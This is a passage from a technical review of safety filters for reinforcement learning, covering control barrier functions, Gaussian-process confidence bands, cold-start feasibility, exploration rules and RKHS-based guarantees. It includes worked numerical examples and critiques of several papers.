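$$p^{\top}\big(f(s_t)+g(s_t)a_t\big)+q-\beta\sigma_f\lVert p\rVert_1\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

where $\lVert p\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $p$. Nothing in this expression comes from measurements of the plant, unless somebody used some to set the kernel. Safety in the first episode depends on the nominal model and a fixed margin, $\beta\sigma_f\lVert p\rVert_1$. If the margin is too small, the filter will make the same mistake at every step until the episode ends.

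RL-CBF could have updated its GP more often. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) combines a barrier filter with a GP that takes in new data while the controller is running. This shortens the period in which the filter depends on the prior band, but the GP still has no data when the controller takes its first action.

A one-dimensional example shows how much depends on the prior standard deviation. The plant is

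$$x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t+d,$$

with a boundary at $x=1$, so $h(x)=1-x$. The current state is 0.8, the true $d$ is 0.2, and the actions range from $-0.5$ to 0.5. The filter uses $\eta=0.5$ and a band of two standard deviations. The margin is 0.2 now and must be at least 0.1 after the step, which gives

$$0.2-a-\mu-2\sigma\ \ge\ 0.1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad a\ \le\ 0.1-\mu-2\sigma.$$

If the untrained policy proposes $a=0.3$, the next state without a filter would be 1.3. With a filter and no data, $\mu=0$ and the result depends on $\sigma$.

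| Prior $\sigma$ | Condition on the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $a\le 0.08$ | The filter applies 0.08 and the next state is 1.08, which is unsafe |
| 0.1 | $a\le -0.1$ | The filter applies $-0.1$ and the next state is 0.9, which is safe |
| 0.4 | $a\le -0.7$ | No available action passes, so the filter is infeasible |

With $\sigma=0.1$, the band extends exactly to the true $d$, and the margin halves as intended. With $\sigma=0.01$, the band runs from $-0.02$ to $0.02$ and falls far short of $d$. The filter cuts the action by almost three quarters, but the plant still leaves the safe set. With $\sigma=0.4$, the quadratic program would need slack and would apply $-0.5$, the strongest inward action.

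A value of $\sigma$ that is safe for one step may not be safe for a whole episode. With $\sigma=0.07$, the band does not contain $d$, but the next state, 0.96, is still inside the boundary because $\eta=0.5$ reserves half of the margin. If the policy keeps pushing outwards, the following state is 1.04, which is outside the boundary. An error beyond the band has the same effect as slack: if $d$ exceeds the top of the band by $e$, the margin satisfies $h_{t+1}\ge(1-\eta)h_t-e$, and the plant can drift up to $e/\eta$ past the boundary. For $\sigma=0.01$, the excess $e$ is 0.18, so a policy that always pushes outwards drives the state towards 1.36.

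The plant stays safe for the whole first episode only if $\sigma$ is at least 0.1, and an acceptable action remains at $x=0.8$ only if $\sigma$ is at most 0.3. This range spans a factor of three in the standard deviation, or nine in the signal variance, and before the first step there are no data to locate it.

### The 2019 experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF in two simulated tasks. In each task, they ran the learning algorithms TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG) with and without the filter. DDPG also learns to estimate each action's long-term value.

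In the pendulum task, neither learner ever left the safe region during training when the filter was on, even though the nominal model's mass and length were off by 40%. Without the filter, both went far outside the one-radian limit. The filtered learners also found a good policy sooner and more reliably.

In the other task, the controller drove the fourth of five cars on a straight road and tried to save fuel in congested traffic. The filter enforced a minimum gap of two metres to the neighbouring cars. The controller's model omitted drag and misestimated how strongly the other drivers react, and the simulator added random noise to every car's acceleration. The filtered learners had no violations. Without the filter, almost every trial included collisions, even late in training, although the reward penalised gaps below three metres. DDPG never found a good policy for this task, with or without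 the filter, but the filtered version stayed safe throughout, which is the paper's clearest evidence that the filter's protection does not depend on a good policy.

The filter had an advantage in the comparison because the unfiltered learners had no nominal model. Both plants also had strong actuators. Holding the pendulum still at one radian takes a torque of about 4, or about 8 according to the nominal model, and the motor could deliver 15. The appendix lists accelerations between $-100$ and 100 for the cars. If the unit is metres per second squared, as the distances in metres suggest, that is around ten times what a road car can manage. Weaker actuators would have made acceptable actions harder to find, and the experiments provide little evidence about that case.

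### When the error depends on the action

RL-CBF's guarantee assumes that $d$ depends only on the state, but the pendulum's model error also depends on the torque. The following calculations, which are not in Cheng and colleagues' paper, show how much this matters.

A torque $u$ produces an angular acceleration of $3u$ in the simulated pendulum and about $1.09u$ in the nominal model, a difference of $1.91u$. The error in the gravity term is $4.2\sin\theta$, which is about 3.5 at the edge of the safe region. The torque error is larger than that at a torque of 2, and about eight times as large at the full torque of 15. Most of the model's error can therefore depend on the action, and a function of the state alone cannot represent that part.

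The motor delivers 2.74 times the predicted effect in either direction. This usually helps at the nearer boundary when the filter pushes the pendulum inwards, but it can be dangerous when the filter allows an outward action. On the simplified plant $x_{t+1}=x_t+2.74a_t$ with nominal model $x_{t+1}=x_t+a_t$, the filter from the previous example permits $a\le 0.5-2\sigma$ at the centre. With $\sigma=0.1$, the largest permitted action leads to 0.82. With $\sigma=0.01$, it leads to 1.32, so the plant can go from the centre to beyond the boundary in a single step. The centre is more dangerous than the area near the boundary here because the error grows with the action and the filter allows larger actions at the centre. If the error depended only on the state, predictions near the boundary would matter most.

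More data can make this problem worse. Suppose that during the first episode the controller always applied $-0.2$ near $x=0.8$. Each step moved the plant by $-0.548$ when the nominal model predicted $-0.2$, so the GP fits the motor's extra strength as an inward drift of the plant, with $d$ about $-0.35$ there. If the standard deviation has shrunk to 0.01, the filter now allows actions up to $0.1+0.35-0.02=0.43$. A new policy that applies 0.43 sends the plant to about 1.97.

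Cheng and colleagues saw no exits in their simulations despite this mismatch. The strong motor probably helped, and RL-CBF may also have helped by updating each policy around the actions it has already used, which limits sudden changes. A GP that includes the action among its inputs can represent the error properly, but it needs data about different actions. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) gives the example of one car following another. When the uncertainty about the rear car's brakes reaches a critical level, that car brakes to measure their effect while it can still keep its distance.

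### Filters that look further ahead

The barrier condition constrains only the next step because $h$ is supposed to contain the necessary information about later steps. Other filters get that information in different ways.

| Type of filter | Needed in advance | Calculation at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | A valid barrier function | Optimise the current action |
| Reachability | The largest safe set, usually computed on a grid | Evaluate a stored function |
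| Predictive | A small set of states that a simple controller keeps safe | Plan a sequence of actions that ends in this set |
| Shielding | A backup controller and a set that it keeps safe | Simulate the proposed action followed by the backup controller |
| Learned backup | A calibrated model and a backup policy trained in it | Optimise the current action against the worst model error |

*Reachability* methods work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the plant can still stay safe. Schoellig and colleagues note that these methods usually approximate the largest safe set closely, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state components. With 100 grid points per component, a pendulum with two components needs 10,000 points and a drone with twelve needs $10^{24}$.

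A *predictive safety filter* does not need a large precomputed set. The filter in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) plans $N$ steps ahead. The plan must respect all constraints and end in a *terminal set*, where a simple controller is known to keep the plant safe. The filter picks a qualifying plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. If it finds no plan at the next step, it can plan again with a shorter horizon, because the rest of the old plan still leads to the terminal set.

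To allow for model error, the filter tightens the constraints at later steps of the plan. At step $i$ it reduces the limits by the fraction

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{i/2}}{1-\rho^{1/2}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a design parameter and $\rho<1$ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. The smaller $\rho$ is, the less tightening the filter needs. In their test Wabersich and Zeilinger used $\varepsilon=0.02$, $\rho=0.99$ and 20 steps, so the limits at the end of the plan were about 38% tighter than the real ones.

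The test was a simulated pendulum that had to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than five degrees past the top. It succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of operation, with no violations. Without the filter, the same learner violated the constraints. The model was a Bayesian regression on nine polynomial terms, not a GP, and it started with a little data from near the hanging position.

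Those initial data matter because the filter only plans through regions where the model's standard deviation is small. In the pendulum test, the standard deviations of the two state components could add up to at most 0.02. With an empty GP, either every plan meets this limit or none does. The guarantee also requires that a plan exists at the first step. A predictive filter with an empty GP can therefore start only if the prior band is narrow, and it is safe only if that band is correct. Wabersich and Zeilinger later warned, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a planning problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and guides the plant back to states where the original filter works.

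*Shielding* replaces the optimisation with a simulation. In model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the policy for one control interval and a fixed backup controller after that. The filter allows the policy's action if the simulated plant stays safe and reaches the terminal set. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Kim and colleagues criticise such filters for judging an action by whether the backup manoeuvre that follows is safe. For example, a car halfway across a junction may be safe if it drives on but not if it brakes, and a shield with a braking backup would reject driving on. They compare shielding with *gatekeeper*, which searches for the longest time the policy can keep control before a safe switch to the backup. Gatekeeper allows the policy to act in every state where model predictive shielding does. Their analysis assumes known dynamics, so both methods would also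 need a margin for model error during a cold start.

If no backup controller is available, RL can train one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, Curi, Lederer and colleagues train a backup policy in simulation against an adversary that can choose any model error inside the confidence band. Training also produces a function $V(s)$, the worst-case expected cost if the backup policy starts from state $s$. The filter looks for the action closest to the main policy's proposal that keeps the expected value of $V$ at the next state below a threshold $\xi$ for every model error within the band. As long as the current state is below the threshold and the training has succeeded, the backup policy's action meets this condition, so the filter always has a solution. The filter needs less computation than a predictive filter because it optimises only one step.

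No violations occurred when the filter was tested on two simulated plants, an aircraft whose pitch angle must not rise above zero and a two-legged running robot with a speed limit. The robot slows down if no action is applied, so the learned backup policy was essential only for the aircraft. The model was an ensemble of five neural networks, trained on ten episodes of 1,000 steps each that the controller had collected with random actions. Those actions were chosen without the learned safe policy and happened to be safe from the chosen starting states. The filter's results therefore exclude the first 10,000 steps.

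## What happens when the filter can find no action it considers safe?

A filter with a wide confidence band can reject every available action, as it did in the one-dimensional example with a prior standard deviation of 0.4. At $x=0.8$, that filter required an action of $-0.7$ or lower, but the strongest inward action available was $-0.5$. The true $d$ was 0.2, so every action between $-0.5$ and $-0.1$ actually satisfied the barrier condition. The filter rejected them because the band also included $d=0.8$, and none of them would have satisfied the condition at that value. A single measurement of $d$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.04 would shrink the band to about $0.20\pm0.08$, and the filter would then accept any action up to $-0.18$ at the same state.

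A filter can also be infeasible because the plant itself has no action that satisfies the barrier condition, for instance when its actuators are too weak. The calculation fails the same way in both cases, but more data help only if the cause is missing information.

### When an acceptable action exists

A filter is *pointwise feasible* at a state if at least one action passes its test there. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derived a necessary and sufficient condition for this when the GP must also learn what the action does. Their analysis uses continuous time, where the plant is

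$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u.$$

The dot denotes a rate of change, and $u$ is now the whole action, not the filter's correction to it. The barrier condition becomes $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$. With a single motor, and if the errors in $f$ and $g$ are uncorrelated, the robust version is

$$a+bu-\beta\sqrt{s_f^2+s_g^2u^2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

Here $a$ is $\alpha(h)$ plus the predicted $\dot h$ without any action, and $b$ is the predicted change in $\dot h$ per unit of action. Their standard deviations are $s_f$ and $s_g$. A larger action has a larger predicted effect, but it also increases the square root, which represents the uncertainty.

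If the actuators have no limits, there are two ways to satisfy this condition. If $|b|>\beta s_g$, the band for the action's effect excludes zero, so the controller knows which direction is inwards and a strong enough push always passes. If $|b|<\beta s_g$, some action passes only when

$$a\ \ge\ s_f\sqrt{\beta^2-b^2/s_g^2},$$

which means that the plant must be far enough from the boundary for its present margin to cover the uncertainty.

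An example is the plant $\dot x=0.2+u$ with actions between $-1$ and 1, a boundary at $x=1$, $h=1-x$ and $\alpha(h)=h$. The controller's GP starts with mean zero, $s_f=0.3$, $s_g=1$ and $\beta=2$. Since $b=0$, the condition reduces to $h\ge0.6$, so the filter is infeasible from just past $x=0.4$ to the boundary. But on the real plant, any action of zero or below satisfies the barrier condition at $x=0.8$.

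Actuator limits make feasibility harder to achieve, because an action that would pass the filter may require more force than the motor can deliver. Feasibility at one state also does not guarantee feasibility at the next. *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, the 2022 paper in which a car brakes to collect data about its brakes, addresses this second problem by collecting data before the condition fails.

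### Slack and lower confidence

When no action satisfies the safety constraint, the slack in RL-CBF lets the controller take the action with the smallest worst-case violation. The nominal model indicates which direction to push, and the GP is equally uncertain about every action, so the action that needs the least slack is the one that pushes hardest toward the safe set.

The result is different if the effect of the action is unknown. In the example, the GP has no data, so it predicts no benefit from any action and more uncertainty for stronger actions, and $u=0$ needs the least slack. The state then drifts outwards from $x=0.8$ at 0.2 per second and reaches the boundary after one second. Every measurement along the way has $u=0$, so the GP learns the drift but nothing about the motor, and $u=0$ still needs the least slack.

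*Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (Airaldi et al., 2022), which combines GPs with model predictive control, lowers the required confidence instead. Its GP predicts whether a new set of controller parameters is likely to be safe. If no permitted update reaches the required probability of safety, the algorithm lowers the requirement until one does. This lets learning continue, but it weakens the guarantee just when the model is poorest.

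How far the confidence level must drop before an action passes the filter depends on what the GP has already learned. In the discrete-time example at the start of this section, lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 1.5 (from 95% to about 87% confidence) makes the action $-0.5$, which is safe, acceptable. In the continuous-time example at $x=0.8$, $\beta$ must fall to $2/3$ (about 50% confidence), and then only $u=0$ passes. Once the GP has learned the drift, no confidence level makes an action acceptable near the boundary, because the GP still predicts that every action has zero effect.

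### Measuring before feasibility is lost

A controller can avoid this trap if it measures the effect of its actions while it still has an acceptable one. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Barrier-Constrained Control of Uncertain Systems via Event-triggered Learning*, develop this idea for plants of the form

$$\dot x=Ax+b\,(f(x)+g(x)u),$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are known, the functions $f$ and $g$ are unknown, and $g$ is never below a known positive number $\underline g$. They monitor the ratio

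$$\Gamma=\frac{\mu_g(x)}{\sqrt{\beta_g}\,\sigma_g(x)},$$

the GP's estimate of $g$ divided by the half-width of its confidence band. A ratio above 1 means that the band excludes zero. If this holds at every state, their filter always has a solution, provided that the action has no limits.

The controller normally applies the filtered action. When $\Gamma$ falls to a threshold slightly above 1, the controller takes a measurement, and an *excitation filter* makes sure that the action is large enough to be informative. If the safe action is too small, the excitation filter increases it in the safe direction. The size matters because one measurement with action $u$ reduces the prior variance of $g$ at that state from $s_g^2$ to

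$$s_g^2\,\frac{s_f^2+\sigma_n^2}{s_f^2+\sigma_n^2+s_g^2u^2}.$$

With $s_f=0.3$, $s_g=1$ and $\sigma_n=0.1$, an action of 0 leaves the standard deviation at 1, an action of 0.1 reduces it to 0.95, and an action of 1 reduces it to 0.30.

The paper's constants need a small correction. If the band has half-width $w$ and contains the true $g$, the estimate $\mu_g$ is at least $\underline g-w$. Guaranteeing a ratio of $r$ therefore requires a half-width of at most $\underline g/(r+1)$. Lederer and colleagues print $\underline g/r$, which guarantees only $r-1$. An implementation would need a somewhat larger minimum action than the printed bound implies.

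The main obstacle for a cold start is that $\Gamma$ must already exceed 1 when the controller begins. A GP with zero mean and no data has $\mu_g=0$, so its ratio is zero however narrow its band. The method of Lederer and colleagues can preserve feasibility but cannot create it, so they suggest a suitable prior or some data from a controller that is safe near the starting point.

The guarantee also weakens with every measurement. It holds with probability $1-\delta$ between one measurement and the next, so by the union bound it holds over $N$ measurements with probability at least $1-N\delta$. With $\delta=0.001$ and 50 measurements, that is 95%.

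### Exploring once feasibility is lost

Capone and colleagues let the filter become infeasible and then use the remaining distance to the boundary to learn. Their method comes from *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and observes only the payoff of the option it chose. A standard strategy is to pick the option whose payoff could plausibly be highest. Either the payoff is high, or the learner finds out that the option is worse than it could have been. Here the options are the actions, and the payoff is $\dot h$, the rate at which the plant moves away from the boundary.

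The GP provides a lower and an upper confidence bound on that rate:

$$\mathrm{LCB}_N(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^{\top}\mu_N(x,u)-w_N(x,u),$$

$$\mathrm{UCB}_N(x,u)=\nabla h(x)^{\top}\mu_N(x,u)+w_N(x,u).$$

Here $\mu_N$ is the predicted $\dot x$ after $N$ measurements, and the half-width is $w_N=L_h\beta_N\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_{i,N}^2}$, where $L_h$ is a limit on how steeply $h$ can change and the sum runs over the state's components. The lower bound is used to certify actions and the upper bound to select actions for exploration.

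The algorithm also uses a margin $m>0$, which the paper writes as $\epsilon$. It works as follows:

1. Compute the highest lower bound that any available action achieves. If it exceeds $-\alpha(h)+m/2$, apply the action closest to the nominal controller's proposal among those whose lower bound is at least $-\alpha(h)+m/2$.
2. Otherwise, choose the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Apply that action for a fixed sampling time $\Delta t$ and take a noisy measurement of $\dot x$.
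4. Add the measurement to the GP and return to step 1.

The term $m/2$ makes the filter stop certifying actions while the state is still some distance from the boundary. The controller collects no data while the filter is feasible, so it learns only as much as safety requires. Capone and colleagues don't address how well the plant performs its task in the meantime.

In this illustration of the algorithm, the example plant starts at $x=0.8$ with $m=0.2$, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a sampling time of 0.01 seconds. To keep the arithmetic simple, $\beta$ stays at 2 and the measurements are exactly 1.2 and $-0.8$.

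| Measurements so far | State | Highest lower bound on $\dot h$ | Required | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | $-0.60$, at $u=0$ | $-0.10$ | Explore with $u=1$ |
| 1 | 0.812 | $-0.17$, at $u=-1$ | $-0.09$ | Explore with $u=-1$ |
| 2 | 0.804 | $0.61$, at $u=-1$ | $-0.10$ | Filter accepts any $u$ up to about $-0.24$ |

The first exploratory action pushes the plant towards the boundary. With no data in the GP, the upper bound is $2\sqrt{0.09+u^2}$, which is equal for full power outwards and full power inwards, and here the algorithm chose outwards. The resulting measurement still provides information about how strongly the motor acts. The band for the motor's effect now excludes zero, and an action of $-1.2$ would pass the filter's test, but the motor can deliver only $-1$. The filter becomes feasible after the second measurement.

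Capone and colleagues argue that exploratory actions should not damage the plant, since each is the safest action under an optimistic view of the uncertainty. This argument is less convincing for the first exploratory action than for later ones. The algorithm collects data only when it explores, so unless someone has supplied data in advance, it chooses the first exploratory action using a GP with no data. If the GP also has zero mean, the algorithm chooses an action at the limit of the permitted range, in an arbitrary direction if the range is symmetric.

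### Why exploration ends before the boundary

The safety proof first finds the largest number of measurements the algorithm can need, then shows that the plant cannot reach the boundary before the algorithm has collected that many.

Suppose the filter is infeasible, so no action has a lower bound above $-\alpha(h)+m/2$. By assumption, some action really achieves $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)+m$. The action with the highest upper bound must have an upper bound at least as high as that. Its two bounds therefore differ by at least $m/2$, which means

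$$2w_N(x,u)\ \ge\ \frac m2.$$

Every exploratory measurement thus happens where the GP is still noticeably uncertain. This cannot go on indefinitely, because measurements of a smooth function also reduce the uncertainty nearby. The *maximal information gain* $\gamma_N$ measures the most that $N$ measurements can reveal about the function. Using it, Capone and colleagues show that the filter becomes feasible throughout the safe set after at most $N_{\max}$ measurements, where $N_{\max}$ is any number satisfying

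$$N_{\max}\ >\ \frac{32\,\beta_{N_{\max}}^2L_h^2}{m^2\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}\sum_{i}\gamma_{i,N_{\max}}.$$

Both sides depend on $N_{\max}$, so a solution exists only if the right-hand side grows more slowly than the left. This holds for the squared-exponential kernel, whose information gain grows like a power of $\log N$. For some rougher kernels, the information gain grows roughly like $N^{\omega}$. Since $\beta^2$ also grows with the information gain, the right-hand side grows roughly like $N^{2\omega}$, so this argument works only if $\omega$ is below one half.

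The other half of the proof concerns distance. Before leaving the safe set, the plant must use up the last $m/2$ of $\alpha(h)$. While the filter is feasible in this zone, $h$ cannot fall. While the controller explores, $\alpha(h)$ falls by at most $L_\alpha L_hL_{\dot x}\Delta t$ per measurement, where $L_{\dot x}$ is the plant's top speed through its state space and $L_\alpha$ limits the steepness of $\alpha$. The controller can collect $N_{\max}$ measurements in time if

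$$\Delta t\ <\ \frac{m}{2L_\alpha L_hL_{\dot x}N_{\max}}.$$

The preprint's theorem reverses this inequality and requires $\Delta t$ to be greater than a similar expression that lacks the factor 2. Its proof needs the upper limit given here, and its discussion recommends a high sampling frequency. An earlier version of the work, *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2023), has the correct direction. It limits the interval to the distance to the boundary divided by the top speed and by the number of measurements needed. The direction matters because a long interval can be unsafe. With a sampling time of 0.2 seconds instead of 0.01, the first exploratory action would take the example plant from 0.8 to 1.04, beyond the boundary, before the GP received any data.

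### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees safety over the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. Unlike the guarantee of Lederer and colleagues, this one does not weaken with each update, because its confidence band holds for all states, actions and numbers of measurements at once. It applies to plants of the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ with bounded actions, under the following conditions.

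| Assumption | Purpose in the proof |
|---|---|
| At every state some action achieves $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)+m$ | There is a safe action to find |
| The designer knows a limit $L_{\dot x}$ on the plant's speed | The plant moves only a limited distance per measurement |
| The safe set is bounded and closed, and $h$ has a known maximum steepness $L_h$ | Errors in $\dot x$ translate into limited errors in $\dot h$ |
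| The nominal controller has no jumps or infinitely steep changes | The filtered plant follows a unique trajectory |
| Measurement errors are independent, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and a known scale | The confidence band accounts for noise |
| Each component of the dynamics has a known RKHS norm bound, a limit on its size and roughness relative to the kernel | The confidence band contains the true dynamics |
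| The plant starts with $\alpha(h)\ge m$ | There is room to explore |

Most neural-network policies meet the condition on the nominal controller. The first assumption is much harder to check at a cold start, because it requires a barrier function that is valid with a margin for a plant with unknown dynamics. Capone and colleagues showed in 2023 how to obtain this margin from an ordinary barrier function. If $h$ satisfies the usual condition with $\alpha(h)=ch$ on a large enough region, then $h+m/c$ satisfies the stricter condition. This enlarges the safe set, so the designer must choose the original set conservatively enough that states with $h$ between $-m/c$ and 0 are not catastrophic. With $m=0.2$ and $c=1$, the new boundary is at $h=-0.2$.

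The method therefore starts without a dynamics model but still requires some knowledge of the plant. In the abstract of the conference version, Capone and colleagues claim safety only if the true dynamics belong to the kernel's RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space), the class of functions that the kernel can represent. The known speed limit and the barrier margin are just as necessary.

### The cruise-control and quadrotor simulations

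Capone and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated plants, both with a sampling time of 0.00001 seconds. One was a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and the algorithm had no prior model of the car. The car stayed in the safe set throughout the 100-second simulation. The filter was often infeasible at the start, and the controller explored frequently, but after about six seconds the filter became feasible and exploration stopped.

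The other plant was a quadrotor drone flying near the ground, where the airflow changes the rotors' effect. The controller was given the relation between position and velocity, but not how its own actions affect the drone. In a 50-second simulation, the filter became feasible after about two seconds, and the drone then hovered in place. The theorem covers only a single barrier function, but the experiment used two, one for altitude and one for position, speed and orientation, and alternated exploration between them. An action that looks promising for one barrier function may bring the drone closer to the other's boundary.

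Both simulations started with a kernel fitted to ten data points, so their results may not carry over to a guessed kernel.

Capone and colleagues tested whether the choice of exploratory action matters by comparing their rule with actions drawn uniformly at random whenever the filter was infeasible. They ran 100 simulations from different starting states for each setting, at several sampling rates. At low rates, their method also failed in some runs, but it did better than random exploration. According to the 2023 version, it also needed fewer measurements. The paper defines a failure as a positive value of $h$, which must be a misprint for a negative value, since $h$ is positive inside the safe set.

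The comparison supports the upper-bound rule over random exploration, but it does not confirm the theorem's guarantee, because the sampling time of 0.00001 seconds did not come from the theorem. Capone and colleagues (2023) chose this value to show how the method works in practice, explaining that the theorem can require far more data than necessary. The sample is also too small to establish a very low failure rate. Even with no failures in 100 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

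### Are such sampling rates realistic?

A sampling time of 0.00001 seconds means 100,000 cycles per second, a rate described in the 2023 version as high for many practical applications. In each cycle the controller would have to measure the plant, update the GP and solve an optimisation problem. Simulated time can pause while the computer does this, so the experiments do not show that a real controller could keep up.

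The number of measurements is also a problem. If the filter had been infeasible throughout the car's first six seconds, it would have collected 600,000 measurements. A standard GP stores a matrix with one entry for every pair of measurements, which would take nearly three terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. The filter was feasible some of the time, so the real number was lower, but a controller that explores at this rate can quickly exceed what a standard GP can handle.

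Fast sampling can also make the data worse. The theorem assumes that the noise in $\dot x$ is fixed, which is reasonable if a sensor measures the rate of change directly, as an accelerometer does for acceleration. If the controller computes a speed from two successive positions, each with an error of standard deviation $s$, the error in the speed has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,s/\Delta t$. For a position error with a standard deviation of one millimetre and a sampling time of 0.00001 seconds, that is about 140 metres per second. Halving the sampling time halves the distance the plant can travel between measurements but doubles this error.

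The quadrotor simulation needed such short intervals partly because of its action limits. Thrust could produce accelerations of up to 15,000, which is about 1,500 times the model's value for gravity (9.81) and far beyond what any real drone can produce. Full thrust for 0.00001 seconds changes the drone's velocity by up to 0.15 metres per second. At 1,000 measurements per second, a single exploratory action could change it by 15 metres per second. Capone and colleagues point out that a tighter range of permitted actions lowers $L_{\dot x}$ and so allows slower sampling. The range must still contain an action that achieves the margin $m$ at every state.

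The formal guarantee might require even faster sampling than the simulations used. Suppose the state has one component, the constants $L_\alpha$, $L_h$ and $L_{\dot x}$ are 1, the margin $m$ and the noise standard deviation are both 0.1, the RKHS norm bound is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the maximal information gain is 20. Then $\beta$ is about 1.7, and the theorem requires about 40,000 measurements and a sampling time below 1.3 microseconds. Slower plants can be sampled less often; if the unit of time in this example is an hour instead of a second, as it might be for the temperature of a building, the limit is about 4.5 milliseconds.

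These figures are worst cases, and a plant that visits only part of its safe set needs fewer measurements. The 2023 version also suggests measuring by distance instead of time. The controller divides the remaining barrier value into as many segments as it needs measurements, and takes a measurement whenever the plant enters a new segment. A plant that moves slowly towards the boundary would then need few measurements per second, but at top speed the required rate would be as high as with timed measurements.

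## Can the safety bound be trusted when the kernel is guessed or fitted to random data?

A safety filter is only as reliable as its confidence band. In the one-dimensional example with a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the filter worked as designed and the plant still left the safe set. Safety proofs, such as the 2025 theorem by Capone, Cosner and colleagues, rule this out by assuming something about the unknown function and choosing the band's multiplier $\beta$ so that the band contains any function that fits the assumption with high probability. If the kernel is guessed or fitted to a few random points, that assumption may be wrong.

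### From a band to a guarantee

A Bayesian proof treats the unknown function $d$ as a random draw from the GP, which justifies the ordinary 95% band if the kernel is right. A frequentist proof treats $d$ as one fixed function and only the measurement noise as random. The frequentist approach suits a real plant better, because the plant's dynamics stay the same from run to run, but it requires a limit on $d$, usually the RKHS norm bound $B$.

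The RKHS of a kernel consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, $d(z)=\sum_i a_i k(z,z_i)$, and the limits of such sums. The norm of a sum is

$$\lVert d\rVert_k=\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(z_i,z_j)}.$$

Large or steep functions have large norms. Under a squared-exponential kernel with signal variance 1 and length scale 1, a function that falls from 0.5 to −0.5 over a distance of 1 has a norm of at least 1.1, and one that does so over a distance of 0.1 has a norm of at least 10. With a length scale of 0.1, the minimum for the steeper function would be only 1.1, so a norm bound is meaningful only for a specified kernel.

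Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a bound that a computer can evaluate directly. If $\lVert d\rVert_k\le B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|d(z)-\mu_N(z)|\le\beta_N\,\sigma_N(z)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ and every number of measurements } N,$$

where $\mu_N$ and $\sigma_N$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation after $N$ measurements and

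$$\beta_N=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2G_N+2\ln(1/\delta)},\qquad G_N=\tfrac12\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{K}{\lambda}\Big).$$

The term $B$ allows for the size and roughness of $d$, and the other term allows for noise. $\lambda$ is the GP's noise variance, and the measurement errors must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. The printed formula has $4G_N$ in place of $2G_N$, but the next line of the derivation needs $2G_N$. The misprint makes the band wider than necessary but does not make it unsafe.

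The *information gain* $G_N$ measures how much the $N$ measurements reduce uncertainty about $d$. With signal variance 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1, one measurement gives a gain of 2.3. Taking 200 measurements at the same input raises the gain only to 5.0, but 200 measurements at widely separated inputs raise it to 461. If $R=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the noise term is 3.3, 4.0 and 30.5 in these three cases. Older formulas use the maximal information gain $\gamma_N$ instead of $G_N$, so they usually give wider bands.

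This bound is *uniform*, meaning that it holds at all inputs and after every measurement at once. An ordinary 95% band holds only *pointwise*, at one input at a time. Over 200 steps, the union bound limits its total failure probability to $200\times0.05=10$, which guarantees nothing because it is above 1. Dividing a total failure probability of 5% equally among the steps leaves 0.025% for each and requires a multiplier of about 3.7. In the Bayesian setting, that would give a valid guarantee for the whole run, but only with the right kernel. The uniform bound needs a larger multiplier, which for $B=10$ and $\delta=0.05$ is already above 12 before the first measurement.

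### What happens when the norm bound is wrong

Fiedler and colleagues tested such bands in *safe Bayesian optimization*, a method for tuning a controller's parameters. Each trial runs the plant with one parameter setting and returns a noisy score, and a GP models how the score depends on the setting. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings known to be safe and uses the lower edge of the band to find others whose score should be above a safety threshold. Its original form also uses a known limit on the score's slope. Most implementations replace the theoretical $\beta$ with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

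Fiedler and colleagues tested how often a constant of 2 fails. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements. The GP had the correct kernel. On average, the band missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the band must have failed far more often for some functions than for others. According to the paper, the measurements covered the interval from 0 to 1 but the check covered −2 to 2, so many of the failures may have occurred where there were no data, as at a cold start.

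They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function with norm 10. When $\beta$ was fixed at 2, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. When $\beta$ came from the theoretical formula with the correct $B=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, none did. Lowering $B$ to 2.5 produced unsafe trials in 1,338 runs, or 13%, against a guaranteed maximum of 1%. The table gives results for 100 functions, each with 10,000 runs of 20 trials. Performance is the score at the setting the algorithm judged best, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

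| Band | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Runs that could not start | Final performance |
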